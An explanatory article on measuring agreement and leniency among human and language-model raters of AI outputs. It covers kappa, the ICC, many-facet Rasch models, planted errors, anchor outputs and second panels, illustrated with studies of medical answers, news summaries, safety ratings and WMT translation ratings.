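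Much of the dispute comes from using the word "agreement" for two different things. If an evaluator wants to know how often a second rater would have given the same score, percent agreement measures that directly, and it is high for A and B. If the scores are supposed to show which outputs are better, kappa and the ICC are more relevant. Their values near zero mean that these 20 pairs of scores contain no evidence that the two raters can tell a better output from a worse one. They do not prove that A and B were careless, since the outputs may all have been excellent.

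Kappa is also very unstable when low scores are rare. If A had given its single 4 to one of the three outputs that B scored 4, the two would have agreed on 18 outputs, and kappa would have risen from −0.08 to 0.46. AC1 would have risen only from 0.76 to 0.88. A kappa based on a handful of low scores therefore needs a confidence interval, which will usually be wide. If both raters give only fives, percent agreement is 100% and AC1 is 1, but kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

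Kappa can also rise without the raters becoming more alike. If A had given fives to all 20 outputs and B to 16, they would still have agreed on 80% of the outputs, but kappa would have risen to zero even though their averages would have been further apart.

Counting the cases where both raters chose the rare category is often more informative than any of these coefficients. A and B marked down four outputs between them, but none in common. In Gwet's example, the raters likewise never agreed that a person lacked the trait. The high percent agreement in both cases comes entirely from the common category, as a reader can quickly see from a table of the paired scores.

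Adding poor outputs to the set that raters score may raise kappa. This would be a reasonable test of whether the raters can recognise poor outputs, but the resulting kappa would not describe their agreement on the model's usual outputs. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that nonrandom samples can substantially bias estimates of agreement.

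### Reliability in two medical studies

The scoliosis study discussed earlier had an ICC of 0.047, with scores crowded at the top. Another scoliosis study, *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs* (Vu-Han, Regényi and colleagues, 2026), found an equally low ICC without that crowding. The researchers chose ten common questions from more than 250 on spine clinics' websites and asked two OpenAI models each question once in April 2024. Six spine surgeons, three of them senior trainees, separately scored the 20 answers on a four-point scale from 1 (excellent, no clarification needed) to 4 (unsatisfactory, a lot of clarification needed).

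The median score for every answer was between 2 and 3. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so only about 4% of the variation in the surgeons' scores reflected differences between answers, and the true share could be zero. Averaging the scores of all six surgeons would have raised the reliability to only about 0.20.

The surgeons knew which model had written each answer, and they had not practised using the scale together beforehand. Vu-Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the low ICC. The scoring guide may have been so loose that the surgeons applied it differently, or the surgeons may disagree about what counts as an adequate explanation for a patient. In the second case, a tighter guide would make their scores more alike but hide their disagreement.

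A third possibility is that the 20 answers were about equally good, which would make the ICC low even with careful raters. Percent agreement helps to separate these cases because it will be high if raters agree closely about similar answers but low, like the ICC, if they apply the scale differently. Vu-Han and colleagues describe substantial disagreement among the surgeons, so similar answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

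They found no significant difference between the two models and rightly did not call them equivalent, because with ten questions and scores this noisy, they could easily have missed a real difference.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), a study of oral cancer, is at the other extreme. Six AI systems answered 50 questions about a German treatment guideline three times each, producing 900 outputs. Three specialists in oral and facial surgery scored each output from 1 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity. They had first scored ten trial answers together and discussed their differences, and they could see the guideline's correct answer while scoring.

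The ICC was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity. Both figures measure absolute agreement for the average of three raters, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.04 from the scoliosis study. The formulas above convert them to about 0.89 and 0.48 for a single rater. Vollmer and colleagues describe agreement on clarity as good, but 0.737 is moderate by the thresholds they set in advance, and a single rater's 0.48 would be poor.

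It would be natural to conclude that the specialists judged clarity less carefully than accuracy. But the clarity scores also varied much less:

| Criterion | Range of the six systems' averages | Standard deviations within systems | ICC, average of three raters | ICC, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.54 to 3.80 | 1.05 to 1.22 | 0.959 | 0.89 |
| Clarity | 4.76 to 4.92 | 0.19 to 0.36 | 0.737 | 0.48 |

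Multiplying the variance of the panel's scores by one minus the ICC gives a rough estimate of the variance due to rater error. The typical error in a panel average is about 0.25 points for accuracy and 0.16 points for clarity. The specialists therefore agreed more closely on clarity, and its ICC was lower because the answers received such similar clarity scores. Part of this agreement is due to the ceiling, since raters who all give fives cannot differ. The clarity scores may be good enough to show that nearly all the answers were readable, but they are weak evidence of which system wrote most clearly.

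Training and reference answers probably helped the oral cancer panel, but the contrast with the scoliosis study does not prove it, because the oral cancer answers also varied far more in quality. In a separate analysis of the accuracy scores, differences between questions accounted for 71% of the total variance. The high ICC for accuracy therefore mainly shows that the specialists agreed about which questions the systems had answered well. To rank systems, an evaluator would also need to know how consistently the raters distinguish between answers to the same question.

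### Agreement on scores that are too high

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose that rater C's scores are exactly what the 20 invented outputs deserve, and that three other raters each give every output one point more, up to the maximum of 5. All three would give the same 17 fives and three fours. Their percent agreement would be 100%, and kappa, AC1 and every version of the ICC would be 1. Yet 11 of each rater's 20 scores would be a point too high. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues also point out that standard reliability statistics can be high when raters share a bias.

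In the oral cancer study, the specialists scored some of the material again after the researchers removed citations that might reveal which systems had access to the guideline. The average accuracy score for one of those systems, a version of GPT-5 with the guideline uploaded, rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second. The ICC was 0.965, almost the same as before, so it did not reflect the panel's shared shift toward higher scores. The second round followed a somewhat different procedure, so the rise may not be due to leniency alone, and it is impossible to tell from the two ICCs which average was closer to the truth.

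Vollmer and colleagues suspect that the specialists' expectations contributed. When asked to guess whether each answer came from a system with access to the guideline, the specialists were right 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They may have recognised that system's answers because those answers were more complete, but recognising them could also have led all three specialists to score them more generously.

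A shared expectation of this kind can even increase the ICC. With the earlier variances, the reliability of one rater is 0.50. If every rater adds a point to the same half of the outputs for reasons unrelated to quality, and the scale has room for the extra point, the variance between outputs rises by 0.25. The formula does not separate this added variance from real differences in quality, so the ICC rises to 0.75 ÷ 1.25, or 0.60, even though the scores are less accurate.

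## Estimating how lenient each rater is

In the invented panel, rater A's scores for the 20 outputs average 0.65 points higher than rater C's. If A alone had scored one system's outputs and C alone had scored another's, two equally good systems would have appeared to differ by about 0.65 points. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that the gap could come from the raters, the systems or both.

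If raters A and C both score some of the same outputs, the difference between their scores shows how much more generous A is than C. A statistical model can then use that difference to adjust the rest of their scores.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A common choice in educational and medical testing is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the output, the criterion or the rater. The model describes the odds that a rater gives one score rather than the score just below it:

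ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that rater *j* gives output *n* a score of *k* on criterion *i*. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, and its unit is the logit. The four terms on the right are as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| θₙ | Quality of the output | Higher scores |
| δᵢ | Difficulty of the criterion | Lower scores on that criterion |
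| ρⱼ | Severity of the rater (a lenient rater has a negative value) | Lower scores from that rater |
| τₖ | Threshold between scores k − 1 and k | Fewer scores of k relative to k − 1 |

For example, take an output of quality 2, a criterion of difficulty 0 and a threshold of 1 between a four and a five. For a rater of severity −1, the sum is 2 − 0 + 1 − 1, or 2 logits. The odds of a five over a four are therefore e², or 7.4 to 1. For a rater of severity +1, the sum is 0 and the odds are even. If the three lower thresholds are −1, −0.5 and 0.5, the model predicts these scores for the same output:

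| Rater's severity | Gives a 5 | Gives a 4 | Gives 3 or less | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 87% | 12% | 1% | 4.86 |
| 0 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 4.62 |
| +1 | 36% | 36% | 28% | 4.02 |

A difference of 2 logits between raters multiplies the odds by 7.4 for every output, but the difference in points depends on the output's quality. The lenient and severe raters differ by 0.84 points here, but for an output of quality 5, their expected scores would be 4.99 and 4.95, a difference of 0.04. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a lenient rater's scores is therefore a poor correction near the ceiling.

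Software estimates all the terms together. According to *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a page from Winsteps, the publisher of the program Facets, the best estimate for each rater, output or criterion makes the expected total score equal the actual total. The calculation uses only the ratings that exist, so raters do not have to score everything, as long as shared outputs link them to one another.

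The software can then convert each estimate back into points as a "fair average". For an output, this is the score a rater of average severity would give it (4.62 in the example). For a rater, it is the average score that rater would give to outputs of average quality.

The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) describes a German writing examination in which 18 raters scored essays from 2 to 5, usually with two raters per essay. Rater 10 gave an average of 3.48 and Rater 14 an average of 3.45, so they appeared equally strict. But Rater 14 had received better essays. Their fair averages, which adjust for this difference, were 3.94 for Rater 10 and 3.15 for Rater 14, a gap of 0.79 points. Adjusting for rater strictness also raised one candidate's score from 4.33 to 4.84, enough to move the candidate up to the highest level.

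### Why shared leniency stays hidden

Comparing raters cannot reveal a leniency that they all share, and the Rasch model is no exception. To see why, take any set of estimates and subtract the same amount, c, from every output's quality and every rater's severity. The log-odds become

(θₙ − c) − δᵢ − (ρⱼ − c) − τₖ = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ

The two c's cancel, so the odds between each pair of neighbouring scores stay the same. Those odds fix the probability of every score, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The original and shifted estimates therefore give each score the same probability, so collecting more ratings from the panel cannot help choose between them.

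The software needs a rule for choosing one set of estimates. *Center facet =*, a page of Linacre's Facets manual, describes the usual convention, which sets average rater severity and average criterion difficulty to zero and lets the outputs take whatever values fit. A rater with a severity of zero is therefore as strict as the average panel member, who may be far from accurate.

In the writing examination, Raters 13 and 16 were the most severe of the 18, at 2.09 and 2.40 logits, and they agreed closely. Their severity was detectable only by comparison with the other raters. If they had been the only raters, the same convention of setting mean severity to zero would have placed them at about −0.16 and +0.16, and both would have seemed about average.

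The model likewise cannot detect a bias toward one system that the whole panel shares, as the specialists in the oral cancer study may have shared one. If every rater is one logit too generous to that system, the estimated quality of each of its outputs rises by one logit. Analysts can extend the model to let each rater's severity vary by system, but this detects only favouritism that some raters show more than others.

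Finding c requires information from outside the panel's own scores. The Council of Europe suggests using benchmark ratings or anchoring if the whole group may have been too harsh or too lenient. Even one output whose quality on the scale is known would determine c, provided the raters treat it like any other.

### Consistency and use of the scale

In the writing examination, the raters' severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits despite extensive training. This spread was almost a third as wide as the spread in the candidates' ability. To check that such differences are more than chance, analysts calculate a separation ratio:

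separation = standard deviation of true severities ÷ typical error of a severity estimate

The ratio here was 6.42. A related statistic, the reliability of separation, equals the square of this ratio divided by one plus the square, or 0.98. Readers can easily mistake a high value for a good sign, as a high ICC usually is, but it means that the raters clearly differ in severity.

A rater can be severe and still be consistent. Fit statistics compare each score with the one that the model expects from that rater:

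z = (actual score − expected score) ÷ expected standard deviation

Outfit is the average of z² over all of a rater's scores. Infit is a weighted average of z² that gives less weight to outputs for which the model predicts almost no variation. Both should be close to 1. Larger values mean the rater's scores are more erratic than expected, and smaller values mean they are too predictable. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.5 to 1.5 are acceptable.

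When most scores are high, a few low scores can give a rater poor fit statistics even if those scores are correct. For the rater of severity −1 in the example above, the expected score is 4.86 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a score of 3 is about five standard deviations too low. If this rater scored 20 such outputs and gave 19 fives and one three, both fit statistics would be about 1.4, holding the estimated severity fixed. With 18 fives and two threes, they would be about 2.6, well outside the accepted range. Yet the two threes might be the only correct scores in the set, because those outputs might contain errors that everyone else missed. Poor fit is therefore a reason to reread those outputs before discarding the rater, whose scores could be the best evidence of a problem.

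Myford and Wolfe's *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) describes how to use the model to study rater habits besides severity. One is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an output influences their scores on every criterion. Another is centrality, the overuse of the middle of the scale.

Centrality is harder to detect than severity. Raters who give mostly middle scores are predictable, so analysts once took a low infit as a sign of it. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, explain that halo effects, random scoring and the distribution of scores also affect infit, which makes it unreliable for this purpose. They describe three better methods:

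- Analysts can correlate a rater's residuals (actual minus expected scores) with the expected scores. A central rater scores good work too low and poor work too high, so the correlation is negative.
- They can estimate separate thresholds for each rater. A central rater's middle scores cover a wide range of quality, which pushes the thresholds apart and increases their standard deviation.
- They can multiply the thresholds by a separate number for each rater, which is higher for raters who favour the middle. The model then adjusts the quality estimates for centrality as well as severity.

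Eckes and Jin applied the last method to two sets of examination scores. Centrality changed the ranking of candidates. It was only moderately related to severity in one set and unrelated in the other. Centrality and severity would be harder to separate in an evaluation where most outputs deserve high scores, because a rater who prefers the middle of the scale would score nearly every output too low, much as a severe rater would.

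### Raters and outputs with only top scores

The model can't give a finite severity estimate for a rater who gives every output a 5, because the expected total approaches the maximum as the estimated severity falls but never reaches it. The same problem arises for an output that receives only 5s. In the writing examination, nine candidates received the highest level on every criterion and another nine received the lowest, and the chart of results omits all 18.

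In the invented panel, the five to nine outputs that every rater scored 5 therefore can't show which rater is more lenient. That leaves at most 15 outputs for comparing the raters.

Rater A gave 19 fives and one four, while C gave nine fives and eight fours. If all the outputs were equally good, A's log-odds of a five over a four would be ln 19, or 2.94, and C's would be ln(9 ÷ 8), or 0.12. By this rough calculation, A would be more lenient by 2.8 logits, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 5.1. Most of this uncertainty comes from A having given only one four. If A had given that output a five too, the estimated difference would have been infinite.

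When a rater or output has only top scores, software usually adds an assumption so that it can assign a finite value. Linacre notes that Facets normally leaves these cases out when it sets a facet's average to zero, but that the analyst can include them. Including a rater who gave only fives would pull the average severity down, and every other rater would then appear more severe. An evaluator who reports severities should therefore say how many raters and outputs had only top scores and how the software treated them.

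### A reanalysis of OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the model to reanalyse ratings of news summaries from OpenAI's 2020 research on training language models to summarise text. The 15 raters scored the summaries on factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The data contain 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including language models, people and a method that copies an article's first three sentences.

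At least two raters scored 371 of the summaries. Weighted kappas for these summaries ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These figures are low partly because scores clustered at 7. For accuracy, the raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

Most raters had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient, and the three raters whose scores did not cluster at the top of the scale (Raters 04, 10 and 12) were mostly severe. Rater 10 also appeared to favour the middle of the scale, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend examining that rater's work more closely. This is sensible, but by the proof above, the scores would look the same if Raters 04, 10 and 12 were accurate and the other twelve were too generous.

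The adjustment also changed the ranking of the systems. T5, which was trained on example summaries, had the highest average score of the language models. A model trained on summaries of similar news articles came second, and one trained with human feedback (people's choices between pairs of summaries) came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that average scores misrepresent the systems because some systems had more lenient raters than others.

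There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. The researchers also fitted a simpler model with no rater terms, and the leading human-feedback model had already moved from third place to second there, so some of the change did not come from adjusting for raters. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A lenient rater would therefore raise every system's average by a similar amount, so differences in leniency should not have distorted the ranking much.

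A more serious problem is that the researchers fitted a separate model for each system. Since the Rasch model determines only relative values, each fit has its own zero point. Suppose two systems both produce summaries of quality 2, but the first system's raters have an average severity of −1 and the second's +1. If each fit sets its raters' average severity to zero, the estimated qualities will be 3 and 1. The adjustment corrects for differences among each system's raters but not for the difference between the two groups.

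Using the same raters for every system would avoid this error only if each rater were equally strict with all of them, but the estimated severities varied between systems. Setting the average output quality to zero would be worse, because every system would then have about the same average. The paper does not specify which convention it used or describe any step that put the 19 fits on a common scale.

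The separate fits also leave few links between raters. Within one system's data, each article has only one summary, so raters are directly linked only by summaries that two or more of them scored. There were 371 such summaries across 19 systems, or fewer than 20 per system on average, to connect as many as 15 raters. Some of the severity estimates therefore probably depend heavily on a few scores or on an assumption that each rater received summaries of similar quality.

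Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the system as a facet, but the software could not estimate that version. This is probably because raising a system's term by one logit and lowering the estimated quality of all its summaries by one logit would leave every prediction unchanged. A simpler solution would be to fit all the ratings together with one severity per rater and no system term, then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries.

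The new ranking is therefore weak evidence that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries. The findings about individual raters are more convincing, because the same people appeared lenient or severe across many separate fits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept.

### Putting people and language models on one scale

Researchers also use language models as raters, which raises the same question of whether two sets of estimates share a scale. Two studies from 2026 address it differently.

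Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine language models with people who had rated social media comments for hate speech. The human data covered 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters, who answered ten questions about each comment they read. The researchers first fitted the Rasch model to the human ratings alone. They then held the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from that fit and estimated only the language models' severities and thresholds. This procedure, called anchoring, placed the language models on the human scale.

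All nine language models had lower severities than the median human rater. In this study a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a less severe rater reports hatefulness more readily. This result only compares the models with the human raters. If the humans as a group reported too little hatefulness, models that were exactly right would also have low severities.

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted the model to the language models' ratings alone. The resulting question difficulties were not directly comparable with those from the human ratings, so they shifted one scale until the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. This made the distances between the other questions comparable. The result depends on the assumption that the sentiment question is equally difficult for people and language models, which matching the scales cannot test.

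In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from eight people and 17 language models, who had scored the same 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted each group's ratings separately and found a correlation of only 0.372 between the two sets of quality estimates. This comparison does not need a common zero point, because adding a constant to one set would not change the correlation. Comparing how generous the two groups were would need one. Each fit set the average quality, severity and difficulty to zero, so any overall difference in generosity would appear in the thresholds.

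For some comparisons, Cong and colleagues also fitted a single model to all the ratings, using the summaries that both people and language models had scored to put the ratings on a common scale. The analysis of OpenAI's data needed something similar.

Their results also show that adjusting for severity does not turn weak raters into good ones. The adjustment can correct for a rater who is consistently half a point too generous, but not for a rater's lack of knowledge. The rank correlation between quality estimates from the seven largest language models and those from the full human panel, three experts and five crowd workers, was 0.408. With the experts alone, it was 0.688.

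### When a severe rater is the more permissive one

The direction of the scale matters even more in ratings of AI safety. Niu and colleagues compared statistical methods using DICES, a public collection of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a language model into unsafe replies, with ratings from 123 raters. They used a random sample of 100 conversations and five raters, who answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about whether the conversation was harmful, biased, misleading or otherwise unsafe.

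Rater severities ranged from −0.83 logits for R4 to 1.66 for R5. The difference of 2.49 logits means that, for the same conversation and question, R4's odds of answering "yes" rather than "unsure" were about 12 times R5's. The study calls R5 the most severe rater because R5 gave the lowest scores. But a low score here means that the rater saw little harm, so R5 was the most favourable to the language model, and higher severity means more leniency toward it.

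Each rater was fairly consistent, with infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, but pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. This suggests that the raters applied different standards rather than answering at random. The separation ratio of 11.87, which compares the spread in severity with the error in the estimates, supports this. The study also reports at least ten distinct levels of severity, which cannot be literally true of five raters.

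A single severity for each rater may also be too simple for these data. The model assumes that all six questions measure one underlying quality, but a factor analysis suggested that they measured three different ones. A rater might report political bias more readily than misinformation, and an average of the two tendencies would describe neither well. "Unsure" was also not the most likely answer at any level of harm, so the three-point scale worked much like a choice between yes and no.

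Niu and colleagues add that some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since DICES includes raters of different backgrounds to capture different views of safety. Adjusting for severity would remove those differences as if they were errors. Such an adjustment is easier to justify for ratings of factual accuracy than for ratings of offensiveness.

Some material in the article belongs to a different example, in which three senior scientists rated 40 junior ones. The appendix script randomly generates the scores for 33 of the 40. The remark that a nine-point scale may be too complex must also refer to that example, because the DICES questions had only three answers. The severities, fit statistics and agreement figures above describe the DICES ratings.

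### Assumptions and alternative models

The Rasch model is simple because it makes strong assumptions. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, criticise two of them. The first is that all raters are equally consistent and all criteria are equally good at separating strong work from weak. The second, which the model makes in its usual form, is that each rater's severity stays the same for every output throughout the session. But raters may get tired, learn as they go or judge an output more harshly after reading an excellent one.

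The hate speech study provides evidence that severity is not constant, at least for language models. Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether the severity of each of nine models changed from question to question, and 30 of the 90 model-question combinations differed significantly from what constant severity would predict. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the models significantly more severe.

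Generalised versions of the Rasch model relax some of these assumptions. They multiply the right side of the equation by a number that is higher for raters whose scores follow quality closely and lower for those whose scores are noisy. Consistent raters' scores then have more influence on an output's estimated quality. Mignemi and colleagues also let a rater's severity vary between outputs and depend on the output they scored just before.

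Hierarchical rater models, which Richard Patz and colleagues developed in 2002, divide the rating process into two stages. The output's quality first determines an ideal score on each criterion, the score an error-free rater would give. Each rater then reports that ideal score with some bias and random error.

The extra stage matters when many people score the same output. The standard Rasch model treats each additional rating as new evidence about quality, so the estimated uncertainty keeps shrinking as raters are added. But ten clarity ratings of one answer mainly establish its ideal clarity score, and they are not ten separate pieces of evidence about its overall quality. A hierarchical model keeps the uncertainty about overall quality that remains once the ideal score is known.

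These models need more data because they estimate more quantities for each rater. With three raters, 20 outputs and mostly ratings of five, even the standard Rasch model produces very uncertain estimates of severity, and a more complex model would depend largely on its starting assumptions. The more complex models also don't solve the problem of shared leniency. Lowering every ideal score by one point and raising every rater's bias by one point leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, as long as the scale has room for the lower ideal scores. Analysts usually resolve this by assuming that the raters' biases average about zero, but that assumption is wrong if the whole panel is lenient.

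## Finding out whether raters overlooked errors

A rater who reads a sound output and a rater who misses a mistake in a flawed one may both give a 5. The scores are identical, so analyzing them can't reveal the missed mistake. It also can't reveal leniency that the whole panel shares. An evaluator therefore needs other evidence, and can get it by planting known errors in some outputs or by having the raters score anchor outputs, whose quality the evaluator already knows. The most expensive option is to ask a second panel with more expertise and more time to examine the same outputs.

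### Planted errors

The evaluator inserts one known mistake, such as a wrong dose or a false date, into each of some outputs and mixes them with unaltered ones. The raters' detection rate is the share of the inserted mistakes that they report.

Suppose raters catch 4 of 10 planted errors and flag 5% of the ordinary outputs as containing an error. If every flag is correct, and raters catch natural errors as often as planted ones, then 5% is 40% of the true error rate. The true rate is therefore 5% ÷ 0.40, or 12.5%.

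Raters may also flag outputs that contain no error. Let p be the true share of outputs with an error, d the detection rate, and a the false-alarm rate, which is the share of error-free outputs that raters flag. The share of all outputs that they flag is then

f = pd + (1 − p)a

Solving for p gives the general correction:

p = (f − a) ÷ (d − a)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. When errors are rare, its result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 2% lowers the corrected error rate from 12.5% to 7.9%, and a rate of 5% lowers it to zero because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

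Ten planted errors also give only a rough detection rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 10 runs from 12% to 74%, which leaves the error rate very uncertain:

| Detection rate | Error rate with no false alarms | Error rate with 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2% (lower limit) | 41% | 29% |
| 40% (observed) | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| 73.8% (upper limit) | 6.8% | 4.2% |

If the raters caught 40 of 100 instead, the interval would narrow to between 30% and 50%, and the error rate, assuming no false alarms, would be between about 10% and 16%. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this, because the 5% of ordinary outputs that raters flagged is also an estimate.

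The false-alarm rate is hard to measure directly because it requires many outputs that someone has verified contain no errors. Even if raters flagged none of 20 clean outputs, their false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. It is usually easier to have an expert check the flags. If the expert confirms 60% of them, the raters correctly flagged 3% of the outputs, and the corrected error rate is 3% ÷ 0.40, or 7.5%.

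All of this assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. That was plainly untrue in the WMT 2024 evaluation, where the organisers damaged 12 segments in each batch of 100 with random text. Kocmi and colleagues give the example "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The translation already had a natural error before it was damaged, since "He" should have been "They". A rater may well notice the random text but miss the wrong pronoun.

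The raters' 96% success rate on these segments is also inflated, because it covers only batches that passed a test. When a rater's scores for the damaged segments in a batch were not significantly lower, the organisers discarded the batch and gave it to someone else.

If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, the corrected error rate will be too low. For example, if 25% of outputs contain errors and raters catch only 20% of them, they will flag 5% of outputs. If the same raters catch 40% of planted errors, the corrected estimate will be 12.5%, half the true rate. It is therefore better to plant expert-confirmed mistakes that the model made on other occasions than to invent errors. Even these may be too easy to find, because someone has already found them.

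Raters who know that some outputs contain planted errors may search harder than usual, so their detection rate may not apply to scores they gave earlier. Raters also have to identify the planted error, because a low score could be a response to another error that was already in the output.

Spreading planted errors through the session would also help to show whether raters who speed up have learned the task or begun to skim. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a test of the rating method that WMT later adopted, raters spent about 0.17 seconds less on each successive segment, which made them about 17 seconds faster per segment after a hundred segments. The paper attributes this to learning.

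Experts can miss realistic errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before sending it. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. This is only a rough guide to what a panel of raters would catch, because the physicians were answering patients rather than scoring outputs, and some may have noticed an error but corrected it poorly.

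### Anchor outputs

Planted errors test whether raters find mistakes, but not whether they score everything else fairly. Anchor outputs can test both. The evaluator compares each rater's scores with reference scores, which usually come from experts who had time to check the outputs thoroughly. The pattern of differences helps to separate leniency from missed errors, as in this invented example:

| Anchor output | Reference score | Lenient rater | Rater who misses errors |
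|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but wordy | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Accurate but incomplete | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Well written, with a false date | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Well written, with a wrong dose | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Both raters' scores average one point above the reference. The lenient rater is one point too high on every anchor, while the other rater scores the two accurate outputs correctly and the two with errors two points too high. Subtracting a point from every score would correct the lenient rater's scores but leave all four of the other rater's scores wrong.

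An anchor that deserves a 5 cannot reveal leniency, so the set needs middling and poor outputs, even if the model seldom produces them.

Researchers who study job appraisals have long used anchors of this kind. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1977) had 14 experts rate videotapes of people performing two jobs, then tested 146 students' ratings against the experts' averages, which he treated as true scores. The experts agreed closely, with a median ICC of 0.97, though they could still have shared a bias. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979), actors followed scripts that portrayed particular levels of performance, so the intended level did not depend only on anyone's rating. The nearest equivalent for a language model is an output to which the evaluator has added a known number of faults.

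Anchors should closely resemble the outputs being evaluated. In Borman's 1977 study, students who were lenient when rating one job were not consistently lenient when rating the other, and their accuracy was only moderately consistent across the two jobs (ICC 0.46). An evaluator who measured leniency on answers about medicine could therefore be wrong to apply the same correction to answers about law.

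The reference scores can also be wrong. Wind (2012), in *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment*, compared 20 trained raters' scores for 365 school essays with those of a committee of six to eight experts. She acknowledges that the committee's standard may have shifted as its members tired. Her analysis counted only exact matches as accurate, so it treated a score one point away from the committee's the same as a score three points away. The size and direction of each difference are more useful for detecting leniency.

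### A second panel

A second panel can search the outputs that the first panel scored, which tests the first panel on errors the model really made. If the second panel finds 20 genuine errors and the first panel reported eight of them, the first panel's detection rate is about 40%. This estimate is usually too high because it leaves out the errors that both panels missed, which tend to be the hardest to see.

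Raters who recheck their own work can find many errors they missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators texts already marked for translation errors and let them delete, change or add marks. Some were reviewing their own earlier work without being told. They deleted about a tenth of their marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. By their own later judgment, they had missed between a quarter and a third of the errors on the first reading. Translators who reviewed a colleague's marks added more (59% and 55%, respectively) and deleted between a fifth and a quarter of the existing ones.

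The new marks seem to have been mostly improvements. Riley and colleagues measured how closely different raters' marks matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. After both sides had reviewed a set of marks, agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German. But it remained low, so even careful professionals often disagree about which words contain an error.

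A reviewer may also accept existing marks too readily. Riley and colleagues tested this by labelling random words as major errors, using only words that three earlier raters had all left unmarked. Reviewers kept 13% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese to English translation and 25% for English to German, and one reviewer kept 79%. A second panel should therefore either work without seeing the first panel's marks or be given some false marks as a check.

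### Re-rating the WMT 2024 translations

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, used a second panel to check the WMT 2024 ratings, which had clustered near 100. They took 497 English segments and eight Russian translations of each, one by a human translator and seven by the highest-rated machine systems, for a total of 3,976 outputs.

The original raters were bilingual native speakers of Russian with good records on a crowdwork platform. Popov and colleagues recruited two new panels. The first was made up of in-house raters, also native speakers, who needed advanced English but no degree in translation. They used nearly the same method as the original raters. The second was made up of 13 professional translators, chosen through tests and interviews. The translators worked without time pressure and used a new method called RATE, which has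 five levels of severity instead of two and scores accuracy and fluency separately.

| | Original raters | In-house raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per output | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per output | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per output | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Score of Dubformer, the top system originally | 90.5 | 76.0 | 83.9 |
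| Score of Llama3-70B, the lowest of the eight | 78.2 | 63.2 | 70.2 |
| Groups of systems that differed significantly | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The in-house raters marked five times as many errors as the original raters and nearly eight times as many major ones. The professional translators took more than twice as long as the in-house raters but found only slightly more major errors. Most of the additional errors they marked were minor, so the in-house panel was almost as informative for an evaluator who mainly cares about major errors.

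The change in scores is harder to interpret. Dubformer scored 14.5 points lower with the in-house raters, and every other system scored between 13 and 19 points lower. The similar drops could mean that the in-house raters applied a stricter standard, or that they found errors the other raters had missed and that these were about equally common in all eight systems' work. The error counts support the second explanation, since raters have to notice an error before they can mark it, but stricter raters also mark errors that others consider too trivial.

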